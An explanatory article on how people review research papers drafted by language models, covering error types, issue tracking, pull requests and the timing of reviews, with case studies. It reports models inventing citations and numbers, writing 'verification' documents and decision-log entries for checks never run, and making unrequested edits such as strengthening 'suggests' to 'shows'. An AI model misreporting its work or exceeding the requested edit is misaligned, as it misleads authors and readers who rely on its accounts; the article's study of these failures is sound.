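# Human review of research papers drafted by language models: section-by-section checking, second-model review and the cost of revision

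## What there is to oversee when a model drafts a paper

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a research paper from an outline, a folder of results or sometimes only a question. Researchers who use them this way still have to check the draft, correct it and take responsibility for it. A *model-drafted manuscript* is a paper whose first draft came from a language model, whoever did the research.

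Model use in scientific writing is common enough to show up in publication counts. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). They estimate that researchers posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, after their abstracts first showed statistical signs of model use. The estimate covers light editing as well as drafting, because the team calibrated its detector on human abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. The data end in June 2024.

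### Polishing, drafting and doing the analysis

What a reviewer has to check depends on how much the model contributed. In the lightest arrangement, a person writes the text and the model polishes its grammar and flow. The author knows what each sentence meant before the edits and has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. In a heavier arrangement, a person does the research and the model drafts the paper from notes, tables and figures. Every sentence is then new, and any of them can go beyond the notes. In the heaviest, the model also does the analysis (running code, working through a derivation, choosing which comparisons to report), so the person has to check the results as well as the wording. The review practices below are for the last two arrangements, in which the model writes the first draft.

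Publishers already separate polishing from drafting. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) lists refining language and generating text from prompts as separate activities, and it also counts significant expansion or rewriting of existing text as drafting. The classification excludes model use in the research itself, so when a model both did the analysis and drafted the paper, it covers only the drafting.

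*AISSISTANT* (Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles both the research and the writing for review and perspective papers in data science. Seven agents (model instances with one task each) handle the steps from idea to analysis. Eight more handle the writing, from the title to a final rewrite for coherence, and a person selects which outputs go forward. The designers keep the bibliography out of the final rewrite because a model smoothing text may also alter the titles of cited papers. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the calculations for a quantum field theory paper and wrote the manuscript. He steered it with text prompts and edited no files himself. GPT and Gemini helped with the plan and checked calculations, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which Claude then worked into the paper.

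*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) calls this way of working "vibe researching". In its table of roles, the model writes, and humans edit, control quality and remain accountable. Under full automation, either a model controls quality or nobody does. Fully automated papers still matter for human review because most of the measured error rates come from them.

### What goes wrong in a draft

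A reviewer of a model-drafted manuscript has six kinds of error to look for. The examples are hypothetical, except those from Schwartz's project.

- An invented or mismatched citation: real surnames, a real conference, and a title that no index contains.
- A number that disagrees with its source: the text gives an accuracy of 87% and the table gives 78%.
- A claim stronger than its evidence: the text has one method beating another "consistently", over a figure in which the two curves cross.
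- A derivation asserted but not done: Schwartz's draft had one quantity growing linearly with another, without any working, and the actual calculation made the growth quadratic.
- "Verified" written without a check: asked to confirm its formulas, the model produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in Schwartz's paper.
- Leftover or contradictory passages: Schwartz found "zombie sections", which the model had written and then lost track of, along with notation that changed from place to place.

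Invented citations are hard to spot because each part looks right by itself. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes plausible venues attached to titles that appear in no index, surnames from the right field recombined into new author lists, and titles that closely paraphrase real ones. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that 66 were wholesale inventions and 29 involved a misused identifier, such as a working link to an unrelated paper. A reviewer therefore needs to read what a link opens as well as click it. Human authors got references wrong long before language models, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out, but typically through carelessness, such as copying a reference from another paper's list without consulting the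 original. Invented citations are now frequent enough that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) could estimate how common they are from the rise in unmatched citations over the earlier baseline.

Invented numbers are a smaller problem than misattributed ones, at least where the model ran the experiments. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Searching for the value anywhere in the output accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, so the reviewer has to check which run produced the figure.

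Models seem more likely to invent content outright where the notes have a gap. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave models small results tables and asked for findings that the tables could not support. Without safeguards, GPT-4o-mini made up a number every time and GPT-5.2 did so in 73% of cases. The inventions included p-values and processing times, and neither model flagged what was missing. The test used synthetic data and only three scenarios, so the percentages are rough. Still, it suggests that an author who drafts from notes should check most carefully anything the outline asked for that the data did not contain.

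Overstated claims and reports of work that was never done tend to appear away from the headline result. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) records claimed findings that were not evident from the figures, and descriptions of side experiments that nobody had run, although the writing agent's instructions explicitly ruled these out. They often appeared in the analysis and in the ablations (tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes), which a reviewer may read quickly after checking the main table. A model's statement that it verified something is also generated text, so it needs a record of the check to support it.

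In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) offer a useful general rule that every claim must trace back to something outside the sentence. A citation must lead to an existing work whose content fits the description, a number to a recorded output such as a log, a method description to the code, and a conclusion to the numbers and methods that support it. The team, at Google, audited 75 papers from five automated systems. In the worst system for each measure, 21% of references did not exist, only 42% of papers reported a score that a rerun reproduced, and only 20% described the method that the code implemented. The team's own system did best, with no invented references among 337, so an outside replication would be useful. The papers came from pipelines that run without a human reviewer, so these rates show how common the errors are before human review.

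### Why fluent text hides weak work

Readers used to be able to treat polished prose as a rough sign of care, because someone who could write a clear paper on a subject had usually spent time with it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that in preprints without traces of a model, more complex writing (longer sentences and longer words) went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue, but in preprints with those traces it went with a lower chance. Referee scores from ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. The data cannot establish causes, and publication by mid-2024 is a crude measure of quality. Still, a reviewer who checks a paragraph less closely because it is well written is relying on a cue that no longer works.

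Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested the effect on readers. When the 81 participants saw only the text, they gave fluent fabrications a mean rating of 6.28 and true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a display showed how much evidence supported each text, they rated true summaries an average of 4.15 points higher than fabrications. This result is a best case because the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always correct.

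An author reviewing a draft in their own field should do better than a general reader, though perhaps not by reading more carefully. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors editing abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in the model-written ones than in the human-written ones. Authors who did not know the source were also more confident in their edits to the model's text. The difference came mainly from properties of the text such as readability. Some of the model-written abstracts may have needed less work, so light editing does not prove that anyone missed an error. It does mean that an author's feeling that a draft is finished is weak evidence that the content is sound.

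Each paragraph of a model-drafted paper can look fine while the argument across them fails. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) matched 390 AI-generated papers with human ones on similar problems and measured how well the parts of each paper connect. The share of sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to was enough to identify the AI paper in 90.5% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for the best detector that looks at wording alone. Every human paper in the comparison had passed peer review at a top venue, so this measure may partly reflect quality rather than authorship, but the problem for a reviewer is the same either way.

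Access to the underlying files makes audits of AI-written research much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on detecting hidden methodological failures. Audits from the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would score about 50%. With the files from the workflow, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

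### From dividing the draft to signing it

Reviewing a model-drafted manuscript has eight steps: divide, draft, log problems, check claims, get a second opinion, revise, stop, and sign. Much of the vocabulary comes from software development, where programmers routinely review one another's changes before accepting them.

Before drafting begins, the author divides the manuscript into pieces for the model to draft and sets *review points*, where drafting stops until a person has read and accepted the text so far. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that human approval counts only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality, particularly under *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it.

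Each problem a reader finds is recorded as a numbered *issue*, which stays open until someone closes it with a reason. Some issues come from a *claim check*, which compares one statement, number or citation with the source or data it rests on. Others come from a *fresh-session review*, in which the drafting model reads the text in a new conversation with no record of how it was written, or from a *cross-model review*, in which a different model, usually from another developer, reads it. Either review is less useful if the reviewers have *correlated errors*, meaning that they miss or misjudge the same things more often than chance would predict.

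Revisions arrive as a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits that enters the manuscript only when someone approves it. The approver reads a *diff*, a line-by-line display of what the edits added, removed or changed. Requiring approval makes it more likely, but does not guarantee, that someone has read the new wording before it enters the manuscript. A *revision cycle* is one loop of draft, review, edit and decision on the same piece of text, and it may contain dozens of saved versions or chat messages.

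At some point the author has to stop checking, although a draft with no open issues may still contain errors that nobody has found. The author then signs the paper, which a model cannot do. The preprint server arXiv does not allow models as co-authors on the ground, Schwartz reports, that they cannot take responsibility.

### Recall, precision and F1

Three numbers describe how well a reviewer, human or model, finds errors. Suppose a draft contains 10 real errors. The reviewer reports 8 problems, and 4 of them are real.

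*Recall* is the share of real errors that the reviewer found: 4 of 10, or 40%. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real: 4 of 8, or 50%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44, or about 44%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. If 10 of a draft's 100 sentences contain an error, a reviewer who flags all 100 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 is about 18%. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed error, which can end up in print, may matter more than the few minutes an author spends on a false alarm.

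Precision is easy to measure on a real manuscript because someone can check each reported problem. Recall is harder because nobody knows how many errors the draft contains. Researchers get around this by inserting a known number of mistakes, called *planted errors*, and counting how many the reviewer finds. This measures recall only for the kinds of errors that were planted. A swapped digit is easy to plant, but a formula carried over from the wrong physical system, which Schwartz needed hours to pin down, is much harder to imitate.

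## Dividing the manuscript and choosing when a person reviews it

Before drafting starts, the author has to decide whether the model may write a paragraph, a section or the whole paper before someone reads it. Drafting and reviewing don't have to use the same unit. A model can write an entire report at once, and people can still review it a section at a time.

### Paragraph, section or whole draft

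Errors are easier to fix early, when a person reviews the draft in small units. If the model misdefines a term in the second paragraph, an author who catches it there has to fix only one sentence. Twenty pages later, the wrong definition may already have shaped the methods, a table and the conclusion. A paragraph is also short enough to compare line by line with the notes behind it, whereas readers get tired over a long draft.

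Reviewing paragraph by paragraph interrupts the author, who has to stop, read and answer dozens of times. The author also tends to judge each paragraph against the one before it, so two paragraphs that make the same point ten pages apart will both look fine.

Reviewing one section at a time is a reasonable compromise because each section has its own purpose. A reviewer can ask whether the methods section describes what the researchers did, or whether the results section reports every planned comparison, and co-authors can each take the part they know best. The sections are less consistent with each other, however, particularly when different people or different conversations produce them. Reviewing the whole draft at once is better for consistency and interrupts nobody, but the author then faces every error at the same time, including errors that later passages already depend on.

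*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental writing assistant that stops for review after every paragraph. Before drafting each one, it suggests three to six points, each with a source, and asks the user what to emphasise, add or skip. It then drafts the paragraph, under instructions not to draft another until the user has reviewed this one.

That rule is an instruction to a language model, though, and the same instructions tell the assistant to comply when a user's request departs from the workflow. In one session that Amar and colleagues reproduce, the text had passed its 875-word target and reached 1,150 words while the system's reminders still flagged sections the user had not reviewed. So the rule makes it more likely that someone reads each paragraph before the next one appears, but doesn't guarantee it. Software could require approval by blocking new text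 until the user approves the old, but the user could still approve text without reading it.

Fourteen graduate students tested CoWriter by writing two blog posts each, one with CoWriter and one with the same underlying model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) in an ordinary chat-and-document window. Eleven found CoWriter more engaging, and two preferred the ordinary version. Nine found CoWriter less mentally demanding, while three said this of the ordinary version. CoWriter sessions averaged 62 minutes, compared with 68 for the ordinary version, even though the assistant sent more messages (25 compared with 16), so frequent stops did not slow the writers down on posts of this length.

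The ordinary version also lacked the planning steps, the reminders, the separate reviewing agent and the links to exact passages in the sources. Any of these could explain the preferences, so the effect of the paragraph rule alone is unknown. The closest thing to an error count was an automatic score for how well the citations supported the text, on which both systems had an F1 of 0.84.

Blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words are also much shorter than most papers. Under CoWriter's instructions, a paragraph should take three or four exchanges to draft and one to three to review. An 8,000-word paper with 150-word paragraphs has about 53 of them, so it would take roughly 210 to 370 exchanges, and most authors would read the later ones less closely than the early ones.

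### The outline as the first review point

Whatever unit the author chooses, a person can first review the outline, before any prose is written. An outline takes a few minutes to read, and moving or deleting a section means changing one line. It is also easiest to notice at this stage that there is no material for a planned section, which matters because models tend to fill such gaps with invented content.

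CoWriter's instructions require the assistant to write a heading and one line for each section, note which claims in the sources support that section, and look for sections without support. The assistant may start drafting only after the user has confirmed the outline and the outline is in the document, unless the user explicitly asks to skip ahead.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project that also began with an outline. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini models to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries heat and nutrients across the Atlantic. The assistant produced a 798-word outline. Eight of the scientists took it through 16 versions in 5 hours 17 minutes, and it grew to 2,107 words. They kept the themes of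 81 of the original 82 lines, but 37% of the lines in the final outline had no counterpart in the assistant's version. The assistant had proposed a separate section on mitigation and adaptation, which was gone by the time the assistant drafted the report.

An outline can also fix conclusions too early. The scientists' final outline already listed key findings with confidence levels, such as medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since the mid-20th century. One scientist objected in a message to the co-authors that findings should come out of the assessment and that the group should write them last. This matters more when a model does the drafting, because a model given a conclusion in the outline will probably write paragraphs to support it. If a paper's results are already known, the outline can state them, but for a review or an assessment it seems safer to list the questions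 and evidence for each section and leave the findings blank.

### The AMOC assessment, section by section

The project ran for five weeks in November and December 2025 and had three phases. The first was the outline. In the second, the assistant expanded the approved outline into a full draft and split it into six sections. It then searched a prepared collection of about 1,660 papers in batches for the most relevant sources for each section, and revised the text to cite them. In the third, the scientists took over, with a separate group for each section. They could edit by hand, or highlight a passage and tell the assistant what to change. A paper had to be in the project's evidence list before anyone could cite it.

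In the third phase, the assistant merged the sections into one report with a single reference list, and four of the scientists made a final pass. Buck and colleagues recorded the times below, and the last column shows each time divided by the number of versions.

| Part | Words, first draft → final | Authors | Versions | Time | Minutes per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 798 → 2,107 | 8 | 16 | 5 h 17 min | 20 |
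| Introduction | 501 → 526 | 1 | 2 | 30 min | 15 |
| Physical basis | 410 → 1,400 | 3 | 9 | 3 h 30 min | 23 |
| Evidence for variability and slowdown | 675 → 2,376 | 4 | 30 | 14 h 48 min | 30 |
| Tipping points debate | 606 → 1,662 | 4 | 12 | 4 h 28 min | 22 |
| Impacts, risks and vulnerabilities | 785 → 1,345 | 6 | 20 | 9 h 47 min | 29 |
| Conclusion and priorities | 498 → 960 | 3 | 5 | 45 min | 9 |
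| Full report | 7,787 → 7,918 | 4 | 10 | 7 h 28 min | 45 |
| Total | | 13 | 104 | 46 h 33 min | 27 |

The evidence section took about 30 times as long as the introduction, because it went through 15 times as many versions and each version took about twice as long. Its references also grew the most, from 7 to 31. The impacts section took the most time for its length, about 44 minutes per 100 words of final text, compared with about 6 for the introduction. Giving every section the same number of reviews would have wasted time on the introduction and ended review of the evidence section far too early.

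Buck and colleagues counted 104 saved versions, which their abstract calls "revision cycles". A scientist typically made several changes in a session and then submitted one version, so the true number of cycles could be higher or lower. The hours are also approximate, because they total the time each scientist spent logged in, with a cut-off after 15 minutes of inactivity, and leave out any reading on paper or in another program.

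#### Who wrote the final text

Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 (58.3%) had no counterpart in the assistant's first full draft, and Buck and colleagues credit those sentences to the scientists. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (93.9%) had a counterpart in the final report. Gemini matched the sentences, and one of the authors then checked every pair by hand and found no mistakes.

For both percentages, a sentence counts as matched if the other version has a sentence on the same theme, even one that makes a different claim. The draft stated that the scientific community had reached consensus that the circulation is weakening and that human influence is a significant cause. The scientists changed this to say that several lines of evidence suggest it "may have weakened". This counts as a match, so the 93.9% retention figure includes sentences that the scientists contradicted. They also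 lowered the report's confidence that humans had caused a weakening from medium to low. An author who saw only the retention figure could conclude that the draft needed little correction, although it overstated its central claims.

The 58.3% of the report is better understood as material that entered during human review, whoever worded it, than as text the scientists typed themselves. The assistant carried out about 80% of all revisions, mostly on their instructions. Gemini itself estimated that the AI contributed about a quarter of the content of those revisions. Buck and colleagues treat that estimate as exploratory because nobody could easily validate it.

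#### Convergence and its limits

To see whether the text was settling, the team compared 39 versions of the full report with the final one. They turned each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated

similarity = 1 / (1 + d),

where *d* is the distance between a version and the final report. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. The score rose almost without interruption. The report changed quickly over the first nine versions, then in smaller, local ways, and finally only in details.

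This shows that the edits became smaller, but it is little evidence that the report is right, since a group can settle on a mistake. Nobody can calculate the score until the final version exists, but the team also compared each version with the previous one, which an author could do while the work continues.

The assessment covers one case on one topic, with no comparison group working without the assistant. The paper's authors include the 13 scientists as well as staff of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The team also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview between the outline and the sections, although nine of the 13 scientists noticed no clear difference.

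The claimed gain in speed rests on the scientists' own estimates. Seven put it at two to three times and four at more than ten times. Nine estimated how long such work would take without the assistant, and most answers fell between 100 and 200 hours. Compared with the 46.5 hours logged, that would be a gain of about two to four times, or less if much of the reading happened outside the tool. None of the scientists rated the report ready for peer review. Eight thought it needed minor polish, and two wanted a significant overhaul.

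For future assessments, several scientists preferred having a small core team lead the drafting and a separate group review the draft, rather than having all 13 scientists write. One wanted experts to sign off on the factual accuracy of every sentence, a smaller unit of review than the paragraphs used in CoWriter.

### Separate conversations for separate sections

A single author working with a chatbot needs another way to keep the sections coherent. Loi (2026) describes one in an appendix to *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, a philosophy paper on how AI systems should weigh the sources of an argument. Loi used one "executive" conversation with Claude to coordinate the project and a separate conversation to draft each section. Each drafting conversation started from a common prompt and summaries of the sections already written, with revised guidance where earlier drafting had shown a need for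 it. Loi supplied the argument, corrected the proposals and decided which text entered the paper.

The summaries serve some of the same purpose as the shared outline in the AMOC project. Unlike an outline, they describe what earlier sections contain rather than what the author planned. They also let the author start each section without carrying over abandoned attempts from the last one. However, they can leave out important details. A summary will probably include the main claim of section 2, but perhaps not the exact definition of a term or the qualification attached to a result. It also goes out of date if the author later changes the section it describes.

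Loi's own account shows why agreement between parts of a project doesn't guarantee accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted an appendix listing the evaluations behind the paper, but it gave the wrong number of evaluations and invented identifiers. Loi rejected it and had the stronger Opus 4.5 write a replacement, which he accepted as correct after checking it against documents that included the project's lab book. In October 2026, two separate extractions from the original log files exposed discrepancies that also affected the accepted version. The lab book was itself a compilation, so an appendix could match it and still be wrong. Section summaries have the same limitation, because they can keep later sections consistent with mistakes in earlier ones.

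Loi's paper shows that an author can accept a part of the manuscript, move on, and need to reopen it months later. The paper is a single case with no comparison, so it can't show whether separate conversations produce fewer errors than one long one.

### Where to place a limited number of reviews

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat the timing of reviews as an optimisation problem. A model produces a text in a fixed number of steps, and a person has time for a fixed number of reviews. At each review the person reads everything written so far, and the model revises it. The aim is to choose the set of review points, *S*, that makes this total as small as possible:

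J(S) = L(S) + c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_K).

Here *L(S)* is the expected distance between the finished text and what the person wanted, and *c(s)* is the cost of a review after step *s*. Luo and Ding assume that the model drifts further from the person's intention the longer it writes alone, that a review removes a fixed share of the resulting error, and that each review costs more than the last because there is more to read.

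A small example with invented values shows the trade-off. A model writes ten paragraphs and the author reviews three times. The first paragraph after a review has an error of 1, the second has an error of 2, and so on. Each review removes 20% of the error, and reading a paragraph takes one unit of effort.

- **Reviews after paragraphs 1, 3 and 6.** The author reads 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 paragraphs. The reviewed paragraphs keep an error of 0.8 × (1 + 3 + 6) = 8, and the four unreviewed ones have 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The total is 28.
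- **Reviews after 2, 5 and 8.** Reading costs 15, the reviewed paragraphs keep 12 and the unreviewed ones have 3, for a total of 30.
- **Reviews after 7, 8 and 9.** Reading costs 24, the reviewed paragraphs keep 24 and the last one has 1, for a total of 49.

Luo and Ding prove that, under their assumptions, the gaps before successive reviews should never get shorter, so reviews belong close together at the start and further apart later. They call this the "nonuniformity principle". If the cost of reading rises steeply enough, the best plan is to use all the reviews on the first few steps. The theorem puts no condition on the stretch after the last review, and Luo and Ding suggest placing that review at the end so that nothing goes unread.

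The result depends on the author rereading the whole text at each review. If the author reads only the new paragraphs, as CoWriter's users can, a later review takes no more work than an early one of the same length, and the same mathematics shows that the best gaps between reviews are nearly equal.

The experiment used 40 papers accepted at ICLR in 2026. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received each paper's title and abstract and wrote a related-work section in ten one-paragraph steps. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stood in for the human reviewer and could see the paper's real related-work section. It also scored the results for coverage and factual accuracy against that section. Luo and Ding compared five review schedules against a baseline with no review, and measured the reviewer's workload as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) of draft text it had to read.

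| Reviews after paragraphs | Text read (tokens) | Mean quality, 1–10 (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 |

Three reviews raised quality by about one point, whenever they took place. Quality scores for the five review schedules differed by at most 0.2 points, and the standard errors are nearly that large, so the data don't establish that one spacing produces better text than another. Three late reviews required three and a half times as much reading as three early ones, and their small advantage in quality could be due to chance.

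A second experiment, in which models built web pages in ten steps, produced larger differences. Pages reviewed after steps 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74 and those reviewed at even intervals scored 7.56, while pages reviewed three times at the start scored 6.21 and those reviewed three times near the end scored 6.58. The experiment had only ten tasks, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was both reviewer and judge. The results suggest that bunching all the reviews together is a mistake, but web pages are very different from research papers.

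A simulated reviewer given the real section is also likely to review better than a human author, who knows roughly what the section should argue but has no finished version to compare it with, and who pays less attention by the third reading. Using the same model as reviewer and judge may also have inflated the benefit of review, because the feedback and the score reflect similar preferences.

In the mathematical model, a step's uncertainty depends only on its distance from the last review, but according to the AMOC figures, the scientists spent most of their time on the two sections on evidence and impacts. There is a good case for an early review, since it takes little effort and everything afterwards builds on it. It makes sense to place the remaining reviews around the sections where the evidence is most disputed, even if this spaces them unevenly.

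### Checks that need the whole paper

Some errors can be found only by comparing sections. A symbol can stand for a rate in the methods and a count in the results. Two sections can both introduce the same background. The introduction can list three experiments when the paper reports two, or the abstract can still describe an effect as "large" after the discussion has been revised to say only that it is "possible". Each passage may agree with the notes its reviewer had. Someone reading only the newest section would also have missed the forgotten sections in Schwartz's draft.

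The AMOC team set aside a phase for work on the merged report. Four scientists spent 7 hours 28 minutes on ten versions of it, 16% of the total time. Each version took 45 minutes on average, longer than for any other part. The report's length hardly changed, but the number of references fell from 79 to 67. The team had developed the sections in parallel, so the group working on the conclusion could not start from finished versions of them.

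Merging the sections also creates new text to review. The six accepted sections came to 8,269 words and the merged draft to 7,787. Combining the reference lists could account for some of the 482-word difference, but so could lost sentences, and a reviewer would have to compare the merged draft with the accepted sections to find out. The assistant also had trouble reconciling the reference numbers, a problem that appears only when lists from different sections are combined.

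Revising one section can change others, even after the merge. In one exchange that Buck and colleagues reproduce, a scientist supplied new text for a single section, and the assistant also renumbered and reordered the citations throughout the document without being asked. Participants reported that earlier versions of the tool tended to make unrelated changes during revisions. An author therefore can't assume that an accepted section is unchanged, and the full read has to come after the last substantial edit.

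A full read works better with a list of things to track through the paper. The author can write down each symbol and defined term where it first appears and check every later use against it, then do the same with the main numbers and each promise in the introduction. This is slow and hard to combine with reading for flow, so two passes may be more realistic than one. The consistency pass should come first, because its corrections change the wording and so can affect the flow.

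## Tracking problems as issues and approving edits as pull requests

A full read of a draft can turn up dozens of problems, from a wrong number to a missing experiment. An author who types each one into a chat soon loses track of which problems the model has fixed, which it has wrongly described as fixed, and what else it has changed. Tracking problems as issues and reviewing edits as pull requests makes the fixes and other changes easier to follow.

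The usual tools are Git, a program that saves successive versions of a folder, and GitHub, a website that hosts Git projects and adds pages for issues, pull requests and diffs. Each saved version is called a *commit* and has a short message describing what changed.

### One wrong number, from issue to merge

Take an invented paper on whether text-message reminders help patients keep medical appointments. A co-author notices that the results section gives a 12% reduction in missed appointments, while the table gives 9%. She opens an issue:

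Issue 14, for example, might be titled "Reduction in missed appointments differs between text and table". The reviewer would quote the sentence "Reminders reduced missed appointments by 12%" from the second paragraph of the Results and note that the "All patients" row of Table 2 gives 9%. Whoever takes the issue would then find out which figure is right and correct the other one, along with anything that depends on it.

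Because the issue quotes the sentence, people can still find it after the page numbers shift. The issue also leaves open which figure is wrong. The author opens the analysis output file, finds 9% for all patients and 12% for patients under 40, and adds this in a comment on the issue. The draft had used a real number from the wrong row, the kind of mistake Alfaqeeh and colleagues found behind most of the unsupported numbers in their sample.

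Only now does the model start work. The author asks it to read issue 14 and correct the manuscript on a *branch*, a parallel copy in which edits leave the accepted text alone. The model commits its edits and opens a pull request. In the diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
- Reminders reduced missed appointments by 12%.
+ Reminders reduced missed appointments by 9%.
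  The reduction was similar in all six clinics.
- This double-digit reduction suggests that reminders are worth their cost.
+ This substantial reduction shows that reminders are worth their cost.
```

The new number is right, and the model has also removed "double-digit", which doesn't describe a 9% reduction. But it has changed "suggests" to "shows", which nobody asked for and the study can't support. The author asks for "This reduction suggests" instead, reads the new diff, and checks the 9% against the table. Then the author *merges* the pull request, which makes the edits part of the accepted manuscript, and closes the issue with a reason: "Corrected in pull request 15. The 12% was the figure for patients under 40. Checked against the results file."

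Some issues are closed without an edit, for example because a co-author misread a table or because the repair needs an experiment that nobody has run. Without a written reason, a closed issue looks the same whether someone fixed the problem, decided it wasn't one, or gave up on it. It is also better for a person to close the issue, because a model that has just edited a passage will usually report that the problem is solved.

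### Keeping the diff readable

Git compares files line by line, so if a paragraph is one long line, changing a single word marks the whole paragraph as changed, and the reviewer has to search for the difference. Many viewers highlight the altered words, but this works badly when a sentence has both moved and changed. Putting each sentence on its own line avoids most of these problems. It doesn't change how the finished paper looks, because the plain-text formats LaTeX and Markdown join consecutive lines into a paragraph. The model needs an instruction to keep the line breaks, since rewrapping the text marks nearly every line as changed and hides the real edits. Track Changes in Microsoft Word also marks edits within paragraphs, but accepting a change removes the mark.

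It helps to limit a pull request to one issue, because models tend to change more than the task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models programs with a bug whose smallest repair was known. Many strong models fixed the bug but also rewrote a lot of working code. GPT-5.5, on its high setting, passed 82% of the tasks, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Tests can show that rewritten code still works, but a paper has no such tests, so a person has to read every unnecessary change. If an issue about one number produces forty changed lines, the author can reject the pull request and ask again without reading them all.

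Rewording and changes of substance belong in separate pull requests. Erick Matsen, who leads a research group at the Fred Hutch cancer research centre, gives similar advice for software in *Agentic Git Flow*. For a sizeable new feature, he suggests one issue for reorganising the existing code without changing what it does, and another for adding the feature. In a manuscript, the reviewer checks that a reworded sentence still means the same thing, and that the evidence supports any new claim. When a diff mixes the two kinds of change, a switch from "may reduce" to "reduces" is easy to miss among forty style edits. Matsen reorganises the code before adding to it, but with prose it probably saves work to settle the substance first, so that nobody polishes sentences that will be cut.

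### How two researchers keep the record

Before the model edits anything, Matsen has it read the project's planning documents, writes an issue with it, and corrects the issue before filing it. The model then does the work on a branch in a new conversation. Matsen prompts it to ask questions first and to stop if it starts to depart significantly from the issue. He reads the diff as the work goes on and saves the parts he likes. The pull request shows everything that differs from the accepted version, and a model reviews it in another new conversation before he merges it.

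By his count, this gives a person three chances to catch a mistake: in the issue, the working diff and the pull request. The post is about code and gives no error rates. For a paper, the issue may well be the best of the three places to look, because correcting a misunderstanding there takes a sentence rather than a rewritten section.

In *Bipartite*, a post about software he has built for running several agents at once, Matsen extends the routine to papers. He treats the manuscript as the authoritative description of the project. Agents pick up issues, work in separate copies of the project and may open new issues, but he decides which of those to pursue, and a person reviews the work before it is merged into the main version. One of the tools compares the paper with the code to find formulas, algorithms or dimensions that no longer match. It has found bugs in code that people wrote, including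 his own, so somebody has to check whether the paper or the code is wrong, as with the 12% and the 9%.

The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, in *Integration and Collaboration in AI Research Work*, describes a written trail that he asks for in the same prompt as the research. He had Claude measure how shares perform in the three years after a company's stock-market launch, and left most of the methods to the model. He specified the records in much more detail:

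- commits at every meaningful stage, with messages explaining why as well as what
- a file named DECISIONS.md, listing each choice of method, the alternatives rejected and a level of confidence
- a file named LOG.md, telling the story of the work in plain language for a co-author
- a count, at every stage, of the observations dropped and the reason.

The model worked alone for about 25 minutes. Its decisions file listed a check of the main result using cumulative abnormal returns, an alternative measure of performance, but the project contained no such calculation. When Goldsmith-Pinkham asked for it, the result supported the original finding, with a shortfall against the market of 17.8%, compared with 19.7% on the main measure.

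A decision log is still worth keeping, as long as readers treat it as the model's account of its work. Readers can judge an entry that explains a choice by its reasoning. An entry that reports a check needs a link to the commit or file with the result, and the author should open that link. Goldsmith-Pinkham also recommends giving the model smaller tasks, which he considers more reliable than telling it to be careful.

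The log also helps in the next conversation, which starts without the content of earlier ones. An entry for the reminder paper might read: "Report the reduction for all patients in the abstract and results. Rejected: leading with the larger figure for patients under 40, which was not a planned comparison." Without this entry, a model asked to make the abstract more striking could well restore the 12% figure.

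Issues can preserve a chain of reasoning too. Goldsmith-Pinkham opened one asking the model to compare the project's first-day returns with published ones. In a new conversation, the model read the issue and found that the project used monthly data, which is too coarse to isolate the first day of trading. He then opened another issue, linked to the first, asking for the analysis to be rebuilt on daily data. The daily version confirmed the monthly results. A co-author who later wonders why the data changed can follow the link.

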